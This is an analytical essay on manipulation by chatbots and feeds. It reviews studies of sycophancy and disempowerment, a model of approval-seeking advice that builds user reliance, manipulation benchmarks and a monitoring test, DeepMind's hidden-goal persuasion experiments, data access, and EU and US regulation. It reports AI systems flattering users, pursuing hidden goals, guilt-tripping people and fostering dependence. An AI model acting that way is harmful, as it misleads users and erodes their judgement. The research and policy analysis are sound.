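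Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated" but ask what to do, accept the answer with little resistance and give up their judgement voluntarily. This point has some merit, because deferring to an adviser is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference in itself as disempowerment. They compare the chatbot's position with that of a doctor, whose control over a patient's treatment makes harm possible but does not in itself cause it.

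However, a patient who defers to a doctor assumes that the doctor would sometimes say no. People who choose to ask a flattering chatbot "am I wrong?" haven't chosen to have their own opinion repeated back to them. Anthropic's remark rules out only a chatbot that pushes people towards its own goals, and advice can mislead in other ways.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowering potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. People misled in this way would pass Frankfurt's test, because they endorse what they are doing, but they cannot take Christman's until they find out that they were misled.

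Higher ratings also create the incentive behind the April 2025 failure. To test whether training would follow that incentive, Sharma and colleagues used a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This selection did not much change how common such answers were. So the scoring model did not favor them the way users apparently did, but it did not select against them either.

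The figures are rough. The classifier was a Claude model judging Claude, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, an undemanding standard on a four-level scale. The count also missed anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but the researchers cannot say whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

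### Reliance that grows with use

Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time, whereas people may come to rely on an adviser over months. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this mathematically. The model describes an AI system that can only give advice, which the user is always free to ignore. It represents reliance as ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, reliance changes as follows:

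new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose Jonas follows none of a chatbot's advice at first, and every message has an η of 0.01. If his reliance doesn't fade, he will follow about 63% of the advice after 100 messages. If δ is also 0.01, the share he follows will level off at one half.

The adviser in the model gets more approval from a user who already relies on it, because such a user second-guesses it less. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the second kind of answer lowers approval by 0.1 points now but raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. If each later round counts 5% less than the one before, the total gain first exceeds the loss in the sixteenth round. An adviser that maximises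 approval will therefore give the most helpful answer throughout a 15-round conversation but start a 16-round one with an answer that builds reliance, and no single message needs to look harmful.

Oberman measures a person's control by what they could still achieve if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. By this measure Jonas loses control as he relies more on the advice, even if it is excellent, because he could achieve less if it turned bad. Benn and Lazar have a similar concern about power that companies hold whether or not they misuse it. Counting this as a loss also makes Oberman's measure stricter than Sharma and colleagues' definition, under which relying on GPS does not disempower someone who can no longer navigate by the stars. In Oberman's model, a driver who has stopped checking the directions has lost control even though his goals have not changed.

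The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Many people use chatbots this way, and more advice could give them more control.

The model is theoretical and does not estimate η or δ from real users. Its assumption that reliance brings approval is plausible, because people rated disempowering conversations highly. The evidence on whether influence accumulates is mixed. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, people's attachment to a relationship-seeking chatbot grew over four weeks. But most of the effect of a persuasive conversation faded within about a month, and people who heard more of the covert chatbot's arguments over eight weeks were no more persuaded than those who heard fewer.

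## How well manipulation can be measured

Researchers could in principle measure whether reliance on a chatbot builds up over months. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues wrote that reliable tools for measuring manipulation by AI systems did not exist, and the third step of the argument depends on that judgement. Since then researchers have built several tests for chatbots. The European Union has also given researchers a legal route to platforms' internal data, but data access has progressed much less than the tests.

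### Four kinds of study

Carroll and colleagues sort studies by whether people really use the system and whether the users studied are real. For each kind of study, the table gives an example and shows how difficult they judged four common problems to be. A dash means the problem does not arise.

| Kind of study | System | Users | Example | Access | Realism | Long time spans | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
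| Live audit | In use | Real | Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Audit with fake accounts | In use | Simulated | De Freitas and colleagues' goodbyes to companion apps | Hard | Hard | Moderate | – |
| Laboratory study | Built for the study | Real | The e-book experiments | – | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Simulation | Built for the study | Simulated | Recommenders that changed simulated users' tastes | – | Hard | Easy | – |

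Only a live audit can show what a working system does to its users, but an audit usually needs the company's permission. Companies have little reason to give it, since a finding of manipulation would damage them. They employ capable researchers, but executives can refuse to fund work that threatens the business.

Audits with fake accounts harm nobody and can show what a system offers to different kinds of user. They can't show how the system affects those users, because a scripted account has no feelings to change. They also usually break the platform's terms of use, which exposes researchers to lawsuits.

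Laboratory studies measure real people, but the participants are typically new to the product and use it for an hour or less. These studies lose less realism with chatbots than with feeds, because researchers can pay for access to the language model that a company uses in its product, though not to the company's private instructions or what the product remembers about each user. Simulations can cover years of use in minutes, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions about psychology.

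It is hard to set a baseline because people change even without the influence of a feed. Jonas, for example, might be a slightly nervous flyer in January and refuse to fly by December. His feed may have caused the change, or a frightening landing in June may have. Randomly assigning thousands of people to two feeds helps separate these causes, since frightening landings should be about equally common in both groups. But someone still has to choose the comparison feed, which involves the same value judgements as estimating how users would "naturally" have changed. A difference between the groups also does not show how the feed caused it. Jonas may have learned something true about flying, or the feed may have exploited his fear.

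### Asking people whether they were manipulated

The obvious shortcut is to ask. This fails in both directions, because people overlook influence that was there and report influence that was not.

Participants in the labelling experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made both errors. Besides the almost 30% who remembered a label they had never seen, about 21% of those who had seen a notice that the chatbot meant to persuade them did not recall it correctly. Suppose a survey about manipulation had similar error rates, so that 79% of manipulated people and 30% of everyone else answered yes. If nobody had been manipulated, 30% would still say yes. If a tenth had been, 35% would say yes, and more than three-quarters of them would be wrong. Real surveys could easily do worse, because it is harder for people to say what changed their minds than to remember a label.

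Surveys may also miss many of the people a chatbot has influenced most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of protecting about 150 people from a manipulative chatbot. One intervention, delivered when people needed it, made them comply with the chatbot less often, but they were no more likely to flag its tactics or to report afterwards that they had noticed any. People who trusted AI more tended to comply more and notice less, though these correlations were modest and the researchers measured trust only after the conversations.

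In *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*, Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi describe a "recognition-behaviour gap", in which people identify a manipulative strategy but still fail to protect themselves.

A better use of surveys is to ask people what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Users can answer without knowing how the feed works, and researchers can compare their answers with the time they actually spend. But the answers may be inconvenient for Meta, which would have to ask the question, and spending more time than planned does not prove manipulation.

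### Scoring what chatbots write

Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, avoid the problem of asking users by scoring the chatbot's words. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 language models for "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. They wrote 660 prompts, with a language model's help, to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

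- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a false friendship to keep the user
- sycophancy
- posing as a person
- producing harmful material
- "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it

Three of the tested models judged all the replies. On average, they found the behaviour being tested for in 48% of the replies, from 30% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

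The prompts were designed to invite bad behaviour, so the 48% does not estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. It also counts some harmful behaviour that is not manipulation, such as helping a user plan a crime, although leaving out this category would only lower the average to 47%. The judges may not have been neutral, since the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. Companies have since replaced all these models with newer ones.

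*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) used human judges to measure manipulation. Three language models wrote whole conversations, including the user's part, in which a chatbot steered someone towards, for example, a paid upgrade. Seven annotators read 553 of these conversations. They saw manipulation in about 84% of those where the instructions called for a manipulative tactic, 75% of those where the instructions asked only for persuasion, and 10% of those where the chatbot was only supposed to be helpful. The most common tactic in the persuasion-only conversations was gaslighting, which here means making users doubt their own judgement.

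The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative, but less well on which tactics it used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.61 for manipulation overall, 0.38 for gaslighting and 0.23 for guilt-tripping.

Contro and colleagues also tested software that could monitor conversations automatically. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 96% of the conversations that annotators had called manipulative. But if manipulation is rare, most of the conversations such a monitor flags could be innocent. For example, if 100 in 10,000 conversations are manipulative and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones, it would flag 96 conversations correctly and 990 wrongly.

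*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges and more recent models. GPT-4o played the user for four rounds in each of 1,000 scenarios, such as someone close to retirement deciding where to put a pension. The researchers told each of 13 models about the user's weaknesses and gave it a goal that it must not mention. GPT-4o also read the model's private reasoning and its replies, and scored 15 strategies, including fabrication and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10.

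Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150, well above the other nine. GPT-5.4 scored lower than these four despite having comparable general ability, so capable models need not be especially manipulative. Instructions also affected the scores. When the researchers told DeepSeek V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point.

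The scores are rough. Yue and colleagues told the judge not to give zeros lightly and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it as a tactic. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of 14 human annotators, so the two sets share only about a fifth of their variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21), though Yue and colleagues present the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The benchmark also measures how well the simulated user resisted, but the researchers had told this user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot hit a weakness, so the measure reveals little about people.

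### Trying and succeeding

A transcript can show that a chatbot tried to manipulate someone, but whether it succeeded depends on the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, measured both attempts and success in nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first rated their opinion of a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented health supplements from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In two versions of the chat, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as making the riskier fund more attractive. They told it not to deceive anyone in one version and to use manipulative tactics in the other. Instead of chatting, a control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants rated their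 opinion again and faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

The table shows how many of the people who started out on the other side switched.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with hidden goal | Chatbot with hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

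In the policy conversations, a language model searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. But the difference in how many people switched, 49% compared with 46%, could easily be due to chance. Petition signing and donations did not differ significantly either.

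A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how many minds a chatbot will change. But the tactics may sometimes work, since instructing Gemini to manipulate raised the share of people who switched by 14 percentage points in the health conversations. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they cannot say whether Gemini used more of them on health or just had more success.

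Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But these are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

Much of the chatbot's advantage over the cards may be ordinary persuasion, because a chatbot can answer questions and adapt its arguments. The gap between the two therefore does not measure manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which also examines chatbots with hidden incentives, better isolates the effect of the tactics by using non-manipulative chatbots for comparison.

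Participants could hardly tell the two versions of Gemini apart. In the policy conversations, they rated the versions 4.25 and 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness. On average, they also leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, although both versions were instructed to push one side.

When simulated users replaced the participants, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% if the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% if it wasn't. If other models react the same way to simulated users, benchmarks like CogManip will exaggerate how often chatbots try to manipulate real people. Results from one country may also not hold in another, since the Indian participants differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

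### Access to platforms' data

Outsiders can test a chatbot by talking to it, but they need data from the platform to study how a feed affects its users. They have been losing access to such data for several years. X withdrew its free service for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

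Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to improve researchers' access to platform data in Europe. Before the Act, access depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers can now request data that are already public if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks, according to the European Commission (2025). For internal data, they must also apply to a national regulator for the status of "vetted researcher". The regulator examines the request and passes it to the platform, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes. Platforms publish catalogues of their data, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers may also request data not listed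 in them.

Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a first-hand account by researchers who applied for TikTok data that day. In February the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, told them that their application had failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, it said they had not proved their status as researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. On 19 May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By the next day researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data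 are under review*. The new access rules had therefore not yet produced any findings about manipulation.

The Act has produced some evidence in another way, by requiring platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), who have helped to build a searchable library of these documents, describe them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Companies write the risk assessments themselves, so the most useful parts are often their admissions, such as TikTok's about the effects of repeated viewing.

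Article 40 may also let researchers ask OpenAI for data on how repeated use of ChatGPT affects people. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the Act now covers ChatGPT, but oddly as a search engine, because the Act has no category for large AI services.

Even good data would not be enough. If anxious users watch more videos about crashes, researchers cannot tell from viewing records whether the videos made them anxious. Finding out takes an experiment that changes what users see, which a right to see data does not allow. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X without the platform's cooperation, but an extension cannot do this inside a phone app.

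### One conversation and many months

The gap that Carroll and colleagues described has narrowed a good deal for single conversations. Researchers can measure how often a model tries particular tactics under particular instructions, and how far it changes people's opinions and choices compared with a control group. The scores depend on the prompts and the judges, and there is no agreed threshold. But companies now have methods for testing a chatbot for manipulation before launch.

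Nothing comparable exists for the influence of a system in ordinary use over months. The experiment on X's feed lasted seven weeks, and the one on the covert political chatbot lasted eight and used a chatbot that the researchers had built. The third step of the argument therefore still holds for feeds and for long-term use of chatbots, at least for anyone outside the companies.

The main obstacle is scale. Suppose that over a year a feed makes 2% of its users half a standard deviation more anxious and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average change is then only 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment needs about

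2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 157,000

people in each of two groups. That is about nine times as many people in total as took part in the study that paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts. A smaller study could find the effect if it knew in advance which users were vulnerable, but the platform is more likely to have that information than a university is.

A large platform could easily run such an experiment, and TikTok's reported control group is already close to one. Even if outsiders could see the results, they would still have to decide whether any change was manipulation, which depends on how the feed caused it and which definition of manipulation they accept.

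## Whether precaution is warranted and what it would require

Outsiders cannot yet measure what feeds and chatbots do to people over many months, so governments have to decide what to do without that evidence. Carroll and colleagues write that "we should not require certainty" before taking precautions. Few people would disagree, since governments hardly ever have certainty. How much evidence is enough is harder to settle, and depends on how much of a burden the precaution would impose.

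### The parts of a precautionary argument

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

A precautionary principle has to specify how serious the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it must exist, and what action should follow. Depending on these choices, it could require a ban on every product that nobody has proved harmless, or only an audit of products that some good evidence links to serious harm.

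Cass Sunstein, co-inventor of the nudge, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid any course that might cause serious harm, and therefore forbid everything, because precautions carry risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Similarly, a government that leaves companion chatbots alone may let some users become more isolated, while one that bans them takes comfort away from people who have nobody else to talk to. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to whichever risk is most vivid. He would still allow special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

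The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions must be proportionate, which he took to require consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also count against it. Efficiency means that governments should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass this test.

A regulator who acts against any serious harm that nobody has ruled out could not consistently ban companion chatbots, because nobody has ruled out serious harm from the ban either. If the regulator instead requires a plausible mechanism for the harm and some experimental support, a duty to test how these apps respond when users say goodbye could meet that standard. De Freitas and colleagues have supplied both, and nobody has comparable evidence that such tests are dangerous.

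Steel's requirements rule out applying a lower standard of evidence to the dangers of a technology than to the dangers of regulating it, but they do not settle how much evidence is enough.

### What a precaution has to be worth

Suppose a new feature in a feed has a 10% chance of causing a loss valued at 100, so the expected loss is 10. A measure that costs 4 and halves the loss saves 5 on average, so ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports it. A measure that costs 20 and removes the loss entirely saves only 10 on average. Justifying it would require a precautionary rule, meaning one that gives a possible harm more weight than its probability alone would.

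A regulator could also run an audit costing 1 before the feature does any damage, and impose the costly measure only if the audit finds a problem. The table compares the options.

| Option | Expected cost of acting | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheap measure | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Costly measure | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Audit that is always right | 1 + (0.10 × 20) = 3 | 0 | 3 |
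| Audit that misses half of harmful features | 1 + (0.05 × 20) = 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Audit that also wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones | 1 + (0.14 × 20) = 3.8 | 5 | 8.8 |

An accurate audit is by far the best choice because it allows the burdensome measure to be limited to the features that need it. But this advantage nearly disappears if the audit makes many mistakes, as current tests for manipulation do.

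Nobody knows the real probabilities. The cheap measure is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 8%, and the costly one if it is above 20%. If the chance could be anywhere between 2% and 30%, always assuming the worst would justify the costly measure, which would save 30 if the chance were 30%. But applying this rule consistently means assuming the worst about the measure too. If its cost could turn out to be 40, the measure would no longer be justified.

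### Injury to judgement

Manipulation may seem to call for a special rule because it can damage the judgement people would need to notice the harm. Complaints and bad reviews usually help to correct a defective product, but people who have been manipulated may not complain. Most of the readers whom chatbots steered towards sponsored books did not notice. Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them, so manipulation could even improve a product's reviews.

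This is a good reason to give little weight to an absence of complaints, but not to stop comparing costs and benefits, because a regulator can raise its estimate of the harm to allow for unreported cases. In the example, the costly measure would break even if the true loss were 200 instead of 100.

It would also be a mistake to treat missing evidence as a sign that the manipulation is well hidden. No evidence could count against that suspicion, and it would apply equally to sermons and government health campaigns. Researchers may still detect an influence that its victims don't notice. The e-book experiments, for example, measured the steering by comparing readers' choices with other people's.

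Another argument is that autonomy should not be weighed against convenience. The law forbids fraud regardless of whether a particular fraud did more harm than good, and it could treat the deliberate, covert exploitation of people's weaknesses the same way. That seems right, but it only supports banning a known wrong and doesn't settle what to do about a feature that may or may not be manipulating anyone.

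Permanent damage would strengthen the case for precaution more than hidden damage does. Most of the opinion changes that researchers have measured faded within months. But nobody has yet tracked children who grew up with companion chatbots, so lasting harm is harder to dismiss for them.

Because manipulation might damage people's judgement, regulators are justified in acting on weaker evidence when the action imposes little burden or is easy to undo. They are also justified in requiring companies to produce the evidence, since companies hold the data, but the possibility of damage does not by itself justify burdensome bans.

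### Audits, incentives and understanding

Carroll and colleagues proposed making audits easier, changing the incentives for building manipulative systems, and improving users' understanding. None has to be very expensive, but the seven cases support some of them much better than others.

The case for audits is the strongest. A test for sycophancy might well have stopped the ChatGPT update of April 2025 before its launch. But simple tests are not enough, because the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to mislead 2% of its users would have passed them. For effects that take longer to appear, a law could require the largest platforms to withhold a suspect feature from a random group of users and show outside researchers the results. This would be safer than withholding a protection from some users, as TikTok reportedly did.

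A duty to test would also remove companies' incentive not to look for harm. At present, an internal study that finds harm may end up in front of a jury, as Meta's documents did, so a company can be safer if it doesn't investigate.

Changing incentives addresses the cause of unintended manipulation, sometimes with almost no loss of engagement. When Facebook stopped rewarding posts for angry reactions, users were as active as before. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, however, penalizing the recommender for changing users' tastes reduced engagement by 30%. Only trials on real platforms can show which result is more typical.

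A company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform. It could also ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. The answer about time is probably the safer guide, because a system that changes people may also change what they approve of. Carroll and colleagues also concede that people may have some wishes about themselves that a platform should not respect.

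Measures to improve people's understanding have the weakest support, since labels did little to change people's choices in the e-book experiments. Labels that disclose a chatbot's aim are more promising, and they cost so little that they would pass a cost-benefit test even if they helped only a few people.

Users like Jonas, who already know they scroll too much, need tools for setting limits more than explanations. A label can even do harm if regulators accept it as a substitute for changing the product.

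### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further and banned some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A case must meet all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
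4. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

Influence that nobody intended may still be covered, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. An effect is enough for the third condition, and according to guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025, a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example by gaming human feedback. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Other laws differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation of financial markets must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in Britain.

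The requirement of significant harm is harder to satisfy. The Act's preamble describes such harm mainly as harm to people's physical or mental health or finances. Undermining someone's autonomy would therefore probably not be enough unless it also harmed their health or finances.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. The ban clearly covers children and may cover people in severe poverty, but someone who is lonely after a divorce fits less easily.

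The table gives a rough judgement of how the seven cases would fare under the two bans if they arose in the EU.

| Case | In favour of a breach | Against | Plausible breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds on Facebook and X | Users cannot see how posts are scored | Ranking is hardly deceptive in itself, and measured effects are small | Unlikely |
| Endless scrolling | Compulsive use by children; a "not interested" button that may not work as people expect | Most features are in plain view, and harm is hard to trace to them | Possible for children |
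| Simulated recommenders | Clear changes in behaviour | No real users | No |
| Targeted persuasion | False identities on Reddit | A changed opinion is rarely a significant harm | Unlikely |
| Paid recommendations | Hidden steering that changed choices | Picking the wrong e-book costs little | Only with higher stakes, such as loans |
| Flattering ChatGPT update | Unintended effects may count | The update lasted days, and plaintiffs have yet to prove that ChatGPT caused deaths | Possible in the gravest cases |
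| Companion chatbots | Guilt and false claims, sometimes directed at children | An extra minute of chat is not a significant harm, and allegations of self-harm are unproven | Possible in the gravest cases |

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is only partly precautionary. The words "reasonably likely" let authorities act before anyone suffers harm, but authorities must still show that the system impairs people's decisions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are responsible for most enforcement, and many countries were late in appointing theirs. Almost two years after the ban took effect, no authority appears to have fined anyone for manipulation under it. The conditions may be too hard to prove, or regulators may find other laws easier to use, such as the Digital Services Act, which the Commission used in its cases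 about feeds.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would require much less proof. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital products.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that other EU laws cover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The new rule would apply to any business with an online interface. An annex lists practices that would always be illegal, such as false claims that a product is nearly sold out, add-ons ticked in advance and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).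 The Commission could extend the list without a new law.

A companion chatbot's plea for a user to stay might also come under Article 10. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so regulators would not have to show that the plea led to a purchase.

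Article 17, on addictive features, would require businesses to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the business could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

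There are also rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf. These matter because a ban on deceptive screens would not help Jonas if he let an agent book his hotel and a business steered the agent. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in such cases.

The rules on personalised advertising are narrower. Businesses would be barred from using profiles to target people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and from basing the targeting on especially sensitive data, such as data about health. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the relevant article omits this ban. An advertiser who inferred loneliness from someone's late-night browsing might therefore escape these rules, though perhaps not the general ban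 on unfair practices.

Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover in cases that the Commission handles itself, but this depends on a separate reform of enforcement, according to *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026). In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

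The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This figure covers more than manipulation by AI, because the proposal also addresses problems such as subscriptions and misleading prices. It includes the value of lost time, which is hard to calculate because an hour spent watching videos is a loss only if the viewer would rather have done something else.

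Digital rights groups think the proposal asks too little of companies. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights, welcomes the list of banned practices but objects that users would have to find and use the off switch themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, compares this to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law"), complains that the proposal is too lenient on addictive features and personalised advertising.

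The critics are right that features like autoplay should be off by default. Users who like autoplay could turn it back on with a tap, and some of the revenue companies would lose comes from viewing that people regret. In its preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook, the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off until users chose them. That figure is weaker support because it leaves out everyone who opposed action.

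Businesses object that the proposal would require too much. Apple, Google and TikTok had told the Commission during its consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Svenskt Näringsliv, the confederation of Swedish businesses, calls the burden disproportionate in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities would all supervise AI chatbots and agents under different laws.

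CCIA also objects to the wider definition of a vulnerable consumer, which would include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune. It fears that companies would have to monitor users to find out who is vulnerable. This is a real difficulty, because software that can detect despair to protect people can also be used to exploit them. Under the articles on personalised advertising and pricing, businesses need not collect extra data for this purpose, which partly answers the objection.

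### The American approach

The United States has no general federal law on manipulation by AI, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the cost-benefit comparison in the example and leaves little room for a special precautionary rule. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's charges that the company had tricked people into Prime subscriptions and made cancelling difficult.

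Americans otherwise rely heavily on lawsuits such as Kaley's against Meta and YouTube. Lawsuits deal with specific evidence about specific products and leave harmless products alone, but they come years after the injury and work badly for harms that victims don't notice. Carroll and colleagues also note that although most American law on deceptive trading does not require intent, courts still treat it as key evidence, and there is little precedent for finding intent in an algorithm.

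The contrast with Europe is smaller on protecting children, since New York and California have passed laws restricting chatbots before anyone has proved harm in court.

### Objections to acting now

Protecting adults from their own choices can seem to conflict with respecting their autonomy. This objection is strong against banning companion chatbots from expressing affection to adults, which would override the choices of people who know what they are paying for. It is weak against a time limit that Jonas sets for himself, which helps him do what he wants on reflection. It is also weak against a ban on secret sponsorship, because Mara never chose to take sponsored advice.

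Free expression is a more serious concern in politics, where each side tends to find the other's arguments manipulative. A government with the power to punish manipulative speech could use it against effective critics. The US Constitution also limits what legislators can do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, though it did not decide whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Rules against false identities and undisclosed payment are safer than rules against persuasive content, because officials can apply them without judging the opinions expressed. Even neutral rules can do harm. For example, a limit on repeated videos about sadness could hide posts that help a depressed teenager feel less alone.

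Precautions can also deprive people of benefits. Some conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories or relieved loneliness for an evening. Such losses are as easy to miss as manipulation, because people don't complain about missing a helpful product that a company decided not to launch. This is a good reason to prefer measures that regulators can reverse if they turn out badly, such as audits and adjustable defaults, over bans.

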